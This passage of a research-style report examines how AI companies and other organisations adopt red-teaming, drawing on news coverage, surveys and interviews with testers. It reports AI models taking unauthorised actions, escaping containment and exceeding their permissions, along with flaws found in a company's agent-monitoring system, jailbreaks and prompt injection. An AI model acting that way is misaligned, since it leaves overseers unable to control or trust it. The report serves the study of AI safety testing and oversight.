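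OpenAI also brought in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That window left out the warning signs of May and June. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators spent six days on site in total and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

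In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. They also agreed that OpenAI could redact their public summary and that they could not disclose the redactions. The pilot began on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Outsiders can rarely enter a company's offices at a day's notice, so the two sides had probably been planning the pilot before then, and it should not be counted entirely as a reaction.

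Anthropic stopped outside testers' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, and stopped its own evaluations for a shorter time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also paused some training. Reuters reported on 31 August that the external tests had resumed, although Gizmodo read the same announcement as leaving the resumption date open. The company had meanwhile changed its containment and monitoring and written rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Those rules matter because the faulty environment belonged to a third party, and each additional outside tester brings another environment that somebody can misconfigure.

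ITPro also listed the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work among the changes. Gizmodo dates the transfer to early April, more than three months before Anthropic first disclosed the breaches, so it was probably not a response to them.

The clearest case of an incident changing adversarial testing came in September, when Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe (a model pursuing something other than what its developers intend). It added tests aimed at the behaviour it had missed. One is a hacking exercise with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution, to see whether the model gives up or breaks the rules. Before July, such a test would have seemed an odd use of time. It may still not be enough, because a model can behave differently outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly warned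 in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which they were obtained.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. The July incidents were only part of the reason for the pledges. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* links Amodei's essay to researchers who had left Anthropic and warned publicly of the danger to humanity.

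Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that the choice drew criticism because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they review.

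METR's arrangement addresses more of these objections. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people got company computers, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

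METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic compares the top tier to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks, though a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

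The access led to a published disagreement within three weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the embedded team probably explains only part of the disagreement. Still, public disagreement with the host company is better evidence of an evaluator's independence than any contract.

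OpenAI took longer and gave less. In October it dismissed three safety employees. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, and named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
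- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics objected more to the conditions placed on the assessors than to the choice of assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can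 establish it independently. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm, and OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unflattering.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme and the assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

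By the end of November, Anthropic's pledge had led to a working team and a published review, while OpenAI's had led to signed agreements. If Apollo's four months began in mid-November, they would end in March 2027. A slower start could still lead to good work, but the difference in access was already clear. The terms reported for both companies cover what evaluators may see and publish, but none lets an evaluator stop a release.

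### Two models that companies held back

The companies kept that power, and OpenAI appears to have used it. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI had, at least on this occasion, reached the fourth level of adoption, at which tests can stop a release.

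One cancelled release is not enough to show whether the attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI more cautious or its models had become more dangerous. The attack is a plausible cause because the flaw was of the same general kind, the decision came eleven weeks later, and another embarrassing escape would have seriously harmed OpenAI. But the company might also have held back such a model a year earlier, had one existed.

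Anthropic's experience makes the second explanation easier to believe. According to Gizmodo's report on the later pauses, Anthropic decided in early April not to release its Mythos model to the public because of what the model could do in cyber attacks. Neither company had disclosed a breach at that point.

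## Surveys of how many organisations test their AI

Researchers can study a handful of developers one at a time, but there are too many deployers for that, so most of the evidence on deployers comes from surveys. Recent surveys put the share of organisations that test their AI at between one third and two thirds. Much of that range comes from differences in what organisations were asked, because a company that checks its AI tools may never have done adversarial testing on them and could truthfully answer yes to one survey and no to another.

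### Two early surveys

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They report in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their systems, but in the results section they give 22 out of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. The 25 in the introduction may include those three by mistake. By the second, more careful count, 88% of those that answered lacked the right tools, or 79% of everyone interviewed.

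Only five of these organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. They were probably better prepared than most, since ten worked in cybersecurity and all had relatively mature machine-learning projects. Some that rented their models expected the provider to make them robust.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The researchers suspected that the accident with Microsoft's chatbot Tay four years earlier was part of the reason, and a financial technology company mentioned Tay by name. Despite their worry, most of these organisations had not yet put protection in place.

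In the paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues call Facebook the first company to start an AI red team, but Microsoft now says it started its own a year earlier.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had already experienced "a circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. When asked to describe the worst case, only five people (3.6%) described something that counted as an attack on machine learning. In one case, workers who feared that automation would replace them had sabotaged the labels on training data. Two others involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, though the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate.

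Of the remaining 19 answers, nine were too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A yes-or-no question therefore produced almost five times as many incidents as the descriptions supported. Later surveys have mostly published only yes-or-no answers.

### Five recent figures

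The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (January 2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third had no process.

HackerOne (2026) surveyed security leaders in January and February at organisations with at least $250 million in revenue, in six countries. HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* gives the sample size as 303. HackerOne (2026) reports that 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. HackerOne selected people who help to track, manage or test their organisation's AI systems, so the survey left out organisations where nobody does any of this. The 66% is therefore probably too high for large companies in general.

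In December 2025 Pentera (2026), which sells automated security testing, commissioned a survey of 300 security executives at US enterprises with at least 3,000 employees. When asked where they direct their penetration testers, 52% included their AI systems.

Applause, another testing company, found a lower figure in 2025. According to Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*, 33% of the software developers and quality-assurance professionals Applause surveyed used red-team testing. The survey's more than 4,400 participants also included consumers, so the 33% is based on a smaller group.

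The largest of these surveys comes from the insurance broker Marsh and CYGNVS, which sells a platform for managing cyber incidents. SC Media reports that they analysed over 9,500 responses from 21 industries in Asia, Europe and North America. About 80% of organisations used generative AI, and one third tested these systems against attacks.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
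| HackerOne, early 2026 | Security leaders at large organisations | Formal tests of at least 61% of their AI systems | 66% |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | Executives and security chiefs, among others | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| Pentera, December 2025 | Security executives at large US companies | Penetration testers directed at AI systems | 52% |
| Applause, 2025 | Developers and quality-assurance staff | Use of red-team testing | 33% |
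| Marsh and CYGNVS, 2026 | Over 9,500 responses, 21 industries | Tests of generative AI against attacks | About 33% |

### Why 64% and one third can both be true

An organisation can review an AI system's security without attacking it. The shop might send its chatbot supplier a questionnaire, read the answers and check where the supplier stores customers' data. It could then truthfully tell the World Economic Forum that it has a review process and tell Marsh that it does not test its chatbot against attacks. If 64% of organisations have a review process and about half of those also attack their own systems, roughly one third of organisations do both.

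The Marsh and CYGNVS survey found a similar gap between documents and practice. 92% of organisations had a written incident response plan, but 67% had never tested their recovery under real conditions, and only 15% ran exercises involving every relevant department. A similar gap probably exists for AI.

Survey results may also depend on who answers. The three surveys in the table that relied largely on executives and security leaders produced the three highest figures. Applause surveyed people who build and check software, and got 33%. A security chief may know about a contract with an outside tester that a developer has never heard of, or may wrongly believe that staff follow a policy. But the executives worked mostly for large companies, which can better afford testing, and nobody seems to have put the same question to leaders and practitioners in the same organisations. Leaders plausibly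 report more testing than practitioners do, but these surveys cannot establish it.

Percentages also depend on which organisations they include, because those without an AI product have none to red-team. A little over 70% of the software professionals in Applause's survey said their organisation was developing AI. If the 33% is a share of all respondents, and only organisations developing AI did red-teaming, the share within those organisations could be as high as 47%.

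None of the five surveys measured how thorough the testing was. An organisation that attacked its chatbot for an afternoon in 2024 could be counted the same way as one whose red team can stop a release. The Forum did distinguish one-off assessments from periodic reviews, which is similar to distinguishing one-off from regular testing, but its question was about reviews rather than tests. In *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*, Stephens reports that 54% of the leaders in HackerOne's survey planned to begin using external AI security testing within 12 months. If none of that 54% already used it, at most 46% of the leaders did. Stephens runs a security-testing consultancy and wrote the article for HackerOne's website.

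The increase from 37% to 64% in a single year is large, and at least some of it is probably real. Fast imitation, new rules, new customer demands or a reaction to incidents could each explain it about equally well. Two data points are too few to tell an S-shaped curve from a straight line.

### Figures that measure something else

Several well-publicised figures that appear to show how many organisations test their AI measure something else. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that the share who use AI in red-team work had risen from 33% to 61% in a single year. It announced this as red-teaming becoming a majority practice. A tester who uses a language model to write phishing emails would count towards the 61%, even if nobody has ever attacked one of the company's own AI systems.

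IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) wrongly reported that 89% of organisations in HackerOne's survey lacked comprehensive testing for their AI systems. According to HackerOne's own text, 89% of leaders at organisations that tested 60% or less of their AI systems reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. These organisations made up about 34% of the sample. HackerOne's confusing headline could explain the mistake.

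HackerOne also publicised a "28-point AI Security Gap", calculated by subtracting the 66% that tested most of their systems from the 94% that had added AI systems during the year. The result is not the share of any group of organisations. It would have disappeared if no company had added AI that year, even if testing had not increased.

*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. It found that 71% of organisations had run no exercise for an AI incident and only 3% had mature written procedures for one. Such exercises don't necessarily test the AI itself. A shop could practise whom to call after a leak without checking whether its chatbot leaks data. An organisation that has not rehearsed may still test its AI, though it seems unlikely that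 many seriously attack their own AI without considering how they would respond to a real attack that succeeded.

Even Pentera's detailed questionnaire does not establish how many companies test their AI. Only 4% of respondents said that their red-teaming or other offensive security work included no AI-related scenarios. That would put adoption at about 96%, compared with the 52% that directed penetration testers at their AI systems. But the scenarios included phishing with AI-generated messages, which tests whether employees can spot a fake. They also included prompt injection, which does test an AI system, and 68% chose it. At least 16% of the companies therefore said that they test for prompt injection but do not direct penetration testers at their AI. A separate red team may do this work, or some executives may have selected more scenarios than their companies test in a survey that took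 about eight minutes.

The risk consultancy Kroll (2026) found that organisations spend an average of 13% of their AI budgets on using AI to test security controls or on testing the models themselves. The figure does not separate the two activities.

### The sponsors' interests

A worrying result might help nearly all these organisations sell their products or services. HackerOne, Pentera and Applause offer testing. CYGNVS (2026) sells a platform for planning for and managing incidents, and has worked with Marsh to train an AI model on past incidents. The SANS survey had 14 sponsors, including several security companies, and ISACA recommends a maturity model owned by its subsidiary.

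The direction of this bias is less obvious for figures on testing than for figures on incidents, where a high number helps almost every seller. A testing company gains if customers think too few organisations test, because the danger then looks neglected. It also gains if customers think most of their rivals already test, because they may want to catch up. Pentera offers its report to security chiefs as a benchmark against their peers, which suits the second sales pitch.

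A sponsored survey can still be accurate, and few organisations without a commercial interest pay for surveys of this kind. The choice of question probably affects the results more than any dishonesty would.

### From 8% to 89% with an AI incident

Estimates of how many organisations have had an AI incident differ even more than estimates of testing. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, a survey of about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, puts the share at roughly 8%, about the same as the year before. Marsh and CYGNVS put it at 89%.

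The surveys counted different things. In May 2026 the security company Check Point reported that 54% of 1,042 professionals had experienced an AI-related security incident. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, the categories included employees' use of unapproved AI tools (41%) and attackers' use of AI-generated content such as phishing emails (37%). Another 24% could not tell whether they had experienced an incident, so even by Check Point's definition the true share could be anywhere from 54% to 78%.

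HackerOne counted attacks and vulnerabilities together. Stephens reports that 46% of its respondents mentioned failures in a model's behaviour, including hallucinations, in which a model presents something false as fact. Almost any company that uses a language model has seen a failure of this kind. HackerOne's wording also seems to cover vulnerabilities that a company's own testers find and repair, so testing could increase the number of reported "incidents".

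Pentera's data allow a narrower estimate. Of its 300 companies, 225 said a cyberattack had compromised them in the past 24 months, and 18% of those said the attackers had affected their AI systems. That is about 40 companies, or 14% of the sample. Some companies that declined to answer may have had the same experience.

| Survey | Share with an incident | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 8% | AI-related incidents |
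| Pentera | About 14% (calculated) | Attacks that compromised AI systems, past 24 months |
| Check Point | 54% | Also staff use of unapproved AI and AI-made phishing |
| Kroll | 76% | Security incidents involving AI applications or models, past two years |
| HackerOne | 84% | Attacks or vulnerabilities, including false or harmful output, past year |
| Marsh and CYGNVS | 89% | AI incidents, with data leaks and failed safeguards among the categories |

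Different definitions don't fully explain why the surveys' figures differ. Kroll's wording looks narrower than Check Point's, yet its figure is higher. McKinsey asked people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, who may not hear about every technical incident, while security staff deal with them daily. These surveys don't show how many deployers have suffered real harm from their own AI, but the more specific evidence suggests that a minority have.

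### How many had an incident and do not test

The figures from Marsh and CYGNVS seem to count against the idea that harm leads to testing, because far more organisations reported an incident than reported tests. We can calculate from these figures the minimum number of organisations that had an incident but did not test.

In the survey, 89% of organisations have had an incident and 33% test their generative AI against attacks, so at least 56% have had an incident but do not test. The share is exactly 56% if every organisation that tests has had an incident, and higher otherwise.

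SC Media does not make clear whether the third refers to all organisations or only to the 80% that use generative AI. If it refers only to the 80%, about 27 organisations in 100 test, and at least 62 in 100 have had an incident and do not test.

But 20 of the 100 organisations do not use generative AI, so they have none to test. On the second reading, about 53 use it without testing it. Only 11 of the 100 have had no AI incident, so at least 42 of those 53 have had one. On the first reading, the minimum is 36. Both figures are fairer than 56 or 62, though they are still large.

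The main weakness of this argument is what counts as an "incident". Since 89 organisations had an incident and only 80 use generative AI, at least nine had an incident without using it. Those incidents may have involved another kind of AI, or an outsider who used AI against the organisation. Red-teaming a company's own chatbot would not stop a criminal from cloning the chief executive's voice to trick the accounts department into paying a false invoice. An organisation that responded to such a fraud with staff training and no red-teaming would still have learned from the incident.

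Many of the incidents must also have been minor, because 16% of organisations had them weekly. In the earlier example of the shop and the insurer, an incident changed the spending decision because it was unexpected. Weekly incidents no longer surprise managers, who may have come to treat them as a routine cost.

The minimum falls quickly if "incident" is defined more narrowly. If 54% of organisations had an incident, as in Check Point's survey, and 33% tested, at least 21% would have had an incident and not tested. With Pentera's 14% or McKinsey's 8%, the minimum is zero, because every organisation that had an incident could also have tested. Combining different surveys gives only a rough illustration, but it shows how much the 56% depends on the loose definition of "incident".

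Readers also cannot tell from the totals whether organisations that had incidents test more or less than the rest. If one third of organisations test, anywhere from 67% to 100% of them could have had an incident, as could anywhere from 84% to 100% of those that don't test. To narrow these ranges, Marsh and CYGNVS would have to publish how many organisations gave each combination of answers.

### Which came first

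None of these surveys published the date of an organisation's first test alongside the date of its first incident, so their results don't show whether an organisation began testing proactively or in reaction to an incident. For example, one deployer might have tested its chatbot in 2023 and had a leak in 2025, while another had a leak in 2023 and began testing in 2025. Both would report testing and an incident in a 2026 survey.

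A few of these surveys compare organisations that differ in their defences or their experience of incidents. Grosse and colleagues counted how many protective measures each practitioner's organisation had, from a list that included documentation, incident response plans and security testing. Organisations where practitioners had experienced more circumventions had more measures (p = 0.012), after allowing for the organisation's size, its experience with AI and the practitioner's estimate of future risk. This is consistent with harm leading organisations to protect themselves. But higher estimates of future risk also predicted more measures, so expecting an attack may have a similar effect. The association could also arise because better-protected organisations notice more attacks. The published result does not separate security testing from the other measures.

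In HackerOne's survey, by contrast, 89% of organisations that tested 60% or less of their AI systems reported an attack or vulnerability. The average for the whole sample was 84%, so the share among organisations that tested more must have been about 81%. With 303 respondents, the difference of 8 percentage points is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

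HackerOne also reports that organisations testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an incident than the others, though at least 70% of them must still have reported one. HackerOne takes the difference as evidence that testing prevents incidents. That may be right, but organisations that can test nearly everything may simply have fewer AI systems or better staff.

In Kroll's survey, 89% of organisations with very low security maturity had an AI incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. This difference is much larger, but maturity covers far more than testing.

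These results are compatible. As with the Israeli firms that Gandal and colleagues studied, harm may lead organisations to adopt defences, which in turn prevent harm, and the result depends on which effect is stronger in the sample.

None of the surveys seems to have asked organisations directly why they started testing their AI. Pentera came closest when it asked companies whether their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing of their AI systems. In response, 44% said yes, 52% said no and the rest were unsure. Since 52% had penetration testers test their AI, at least 8% of all the companies did so without knowing of any such requirement. For companies that tested their AI and had an insurer that required proof, the requirement may have prompted the tests or come after them.

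Half of the executives Pentera surveyed named a lack of expertise as one of their two biggest barriers to securing AI, and 30% named unclear testing methods, but only 17% named a limited budget. If these answers are accurate, cheaper tests alone would not lead most of the companies that do not yet test to start.

Better data on harm exist for ordinary security. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes how Marsh McLennan, parent company of the broker Marsh, compared thousands of organisations' self-assessments with insurance claims. Organisations that ran tabletop exercises and red-team tests consistently had better outcomes. An insurance claim is much firmer evidence of harm than a survey answer, but the exercises may not explain the better outcomes, because well-managed organisations may both run exercises and avoid breaches. The study did not cover AI testing. If Marsh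 also asked its clients when they first red-teamed their AI systems, it could compare those dates with the dates of their claims and count how many began testing only after suffering harm.

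## What red-teamers say happens inside organisations

Interviews cover far fewer organisations than surveys do, but they reveal more about what happens once testers find something. The fullest come from Ren and colleagues, who spoke to 17 people in China about their daily work. Some had found serious weaknesses, and their leaders then pressed them to stop.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Eight worked on AI products inside technology companies, two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, two had joined government projects, and five were university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming.

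The first two interviews were used to improve the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, settled their disagreements by discussion and sorted the 266 labels into 31 categories. Interviews are a good way to find out how testing goes wrong, but interviews with 17 people cannot show how often it does. Participants who recruit their acquaintances may also bring in people with the same complaints, and a junior tester rarely hears all the reasons for an executive's decision.

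Eleven participants said testing came after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. These add up to 15, the number of people in the main round, so apparently nobody described testing that started during design.

Late testing also happens outside this group. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and the researchers' observation of three public exercises. One practitioner told them in July 2023 that much red-teaming of generative AI is "just scanning for normal things that should have been done prior to release". The researchers also point out that public exercises let people attack finished systems but give them no say over systems still in development.

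Ren and colleagues describe three obstacles. Under organisational inertia, testers find few problems because their organisation discourages a thorough search. Under organisational resistance, the organisation refuses to make the changes that a serious finding requires. Under organisational mediocrity, it accepts the findings but removes only the worst dangers.

### Tests that find too little

Familiarity with a model is one source of inertia in testing it. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, where the defenders expect them.

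A manager on a government project made the opposite mistake. He told testers to use their imaginations, reasoning that engineers would already have blocked any attack documented online. Bullwinkel and colleagues found at Microsoft that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They also note that handwritten jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) circulate widely on internet forums. A real attacker would probably begin with the published attacks the manager wanted his testers to skip.

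Government projects and companies also gave testers fixed lists of forbidden words. The outside expert on one government project received 4,000 to 5,000 terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided such a list among themselves and discussed only the words on it. If the shop in the earlier example had relied on such a list, its testers would have missed the leak in the delivery note, because a customer's address contains no forbidden words.

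Ren and colleagues treat the word lists as a sign of mediocrity, because the organisations were doing only the minimum that regulators required. But the lists also limited what testers looked for, so they fit the definition of inertia at least as well. They may be more common in China than in countries with other rules on speech, since several participants' work there involved politically sensitive content.

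Few of the testers used any research on the people they were meant to protect. When Ren and colleagues asked who those people were, the answers included teenagers, people who believe others easily, and "only consumers" of a shopping platform. Expert advice did not always make up for the missing research. Psychologists advised one company on training its therapy chatbot, but users grew confused or impatient when the chatbot gave them standard psychological questionnaires, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

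Better tools could widen the search. Of the 15 people in the main round, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. However, one tester used ChatGPT to rewrite scraped misinformation into many versions, and his whole team adopted the method. He said the red team then began to lead exercises that the defenders used to lead.

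At Microsoft, by contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their own tool, PyRIT, moved their work from fully manual attacks to attacks supported by automation. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Resources probably explain much of the difference, because a company that can write its own tool does not have to accept one that suits somebody else. Microsoft also has an interest in praising a tool it has released, whereas Ren and colleagues had no product to promote.

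### Leaders who wanted the defenders to win

One outsourced tester met resistance from leaders after their team attacked AI software for weather prediction. The team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the system. It also generated false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches, which leaders at first thought could promote the product on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, referring to the team that defends the system in a security exercise. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

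It is unclear whose leaders these were, because Ren and colleagues refer to "leadership" when they report the episode and to "clients" when they discuss it. If they were the client's leaders, the client stopped a test it had paid for because the test worked.

The leaders may have had a better reason than embarrassment. If the sensors were in live use, pausing them could have done damage, and a false disaster warning could have frightened people. But the tester also remembered several leaders hinting that the team's approach was "unsustainable", which sounds more like concern about the findings than about safety.

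Another outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the blue team needed to win, because this would avoid a lot of trouble later. Ren and colleagues attribute such pressure partly to timing. When testers report a basic design flaw shortly before launch, the company has already paid for the design and has to choose between delaying the launch and accepting a known weakness.

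A manager who compares costs might reasonably launch a system with some weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues agree that organisations do not need to address every risk a red team identifies, provided they know about the risks before deployment. This argument does not justify asking the testers to lose, because the company would then not know which risks it was accepting.

### Aiming to be second worst

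A tester who worked on AI-generated content for a shopping platform said safety violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single out her company. The company did not want to be the least compliant firm, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

Her company would have to improve its testing if its rivals improved theirs, but if every firm aims only to beat the worst, standards could stay low for years. The policy differs from purely symbolic adoption because the company does enough real testing to stay out of last place.

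The same tester said the cause was competition for computing power. In her view, leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could give security more staff and processors, while companies trying to catch up saw security as avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. She was describing Microsoft from outside, but Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a permanent team there with its own software, which is consistent with her view.

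At least one company did more than the minimum. When people who tested the therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the company offered to meet them and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The tester who described this called this support a duty, because these users were helping the company.

### From a report to a repair

A finding can lead to a repair only if it reaches someone who can order the repair. One tester in China sent his results and suggestions to the relevant departments, and another tester's team worked out where and how to fix each fault. Two university researchers said that people in their position also reported to regulators, and that companies tended to avoid doing so.

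Amazon's written policy is more specific. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), if a model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the evaluators' report goes to the senior vice-president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards and decide whether to release the model. The evaluation found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to challenge management. One of the three recipients runs the team whose model would be delayed, so independent scrutiny depends largely on the other two. The Chinese interviews suggest that practice can be less orderly than such a policy.

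The next obstacle is money and staff. At Microsoft, the product teams have both. After Microsoft's testers found the outdated video component, for example, the product's developers installed a secure version and moved it into an isolated environment, so that a similar flaw would no longer give an attacker access to the network.

That is the only one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies that ends with a repair. In another, testers checked an image generator for gender bias with prompts such as one about a secretary and a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not mention any change to the generator. The type of problem may explain the difference. They write that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to rank by severity, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.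 A product team can hardly dispute that a file reached an internal server, but it can disagree with testers about what share of the pictured bosses should be women.

Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so the published cases cannot show how many findings led to fixes. Ren and colleagues could report failures that no employer would have published, but they heard only from testers, not from the leaders who gave the orders.

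In China, red teams usually had less standing than the people whose work they criticised. On one project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A larger blue team may be sensible, since repairing a system often takes more work than breaking it. The gap in seniority is harder to defend, because an intern who reports a flaw in a senior engineer's design has little influence if the engineer disagrees.

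Managers also moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography as men complained or left, because the managers thought women were less likely to quit. Most companies offered testers no formal psychological support. Microsoft says its red team draws on research into wellbeing, and the company recommends letting testers step away from disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teaming with other professions that do similar emotional work, where insecure contracts, limited healthcare and a lack of open discussion made it hard to protect workers. If testers resign for these reasons, the organisation loses people who know which weaknesses have not been fixed.

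No red team in Ren and colleagues' interviews appears to have had the power to delay a release. The closest thing to that power was Apple's ability to refuse an app. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the developer under pressure. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The possibility that Apple would refuse the app gave the tests more weight than the red team could give them alone.

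Reorganisations can undo progress even after managers have agreed to a repair. Ren and colleagues cite research by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) on AI ethics work in companies, which found that reorganising teams destroyed institutional memory and important working relationships. Raising a concern then became a personal risk for the employee. Suppose the shop's head of online sales promises to repair the database connection after launch, then moves to another job a month later. The new head may never hear of the promise unless somebody has recorded it and taken responsibility for it. None of the people Ren and colleagues quote describes such a case, so there is little direct evidence of how often red-teaming work is lost this way.

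### What started the testing

These accounts describe how organisations test more than why they started. Ren and colleagues' published sample questions cover people's roles, methods, tools and stress, but not what led their employers to start. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked about motives in 22 interviews with people who create or use collections of attack prompts. But 15 of the 22 were PhD students, whose reasons for choosing a research topic may differ from a company's reasons for paying for a test.

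| Possible cause | What practitioners described | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | Users sharing jailbreaks online (Alvarado Garcia and colleagues) | Whether harm moved any employer to act |
| A client | Contracts with outside testers (Ren and colleagues) | Why the client wanted a test |
| A rule | Official word lists (Ren and colleagues); research on meeting the EU's AI Act (Alvarado Garcia and colleagues) | Whether testing would have begun without the rule |
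| Peers | A red-teaming competition at an AI conference (Alvarado Garcia and colleagues) | Whether companies copy each other |
| A technical need | Weak methods for evaluating models (Singh and colleagues); new capabilities and products (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Whether this is the real reason or a respectable one |

None of these practitioners is reported as saying that their organisation began testing because its own AI had caused harm. The closest case is a software entrepreneur who became interested after Reddit users posted ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Several people saw the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 as the turning point. This was a product launch rather than an accident, but it exposed many weaknesses in public.

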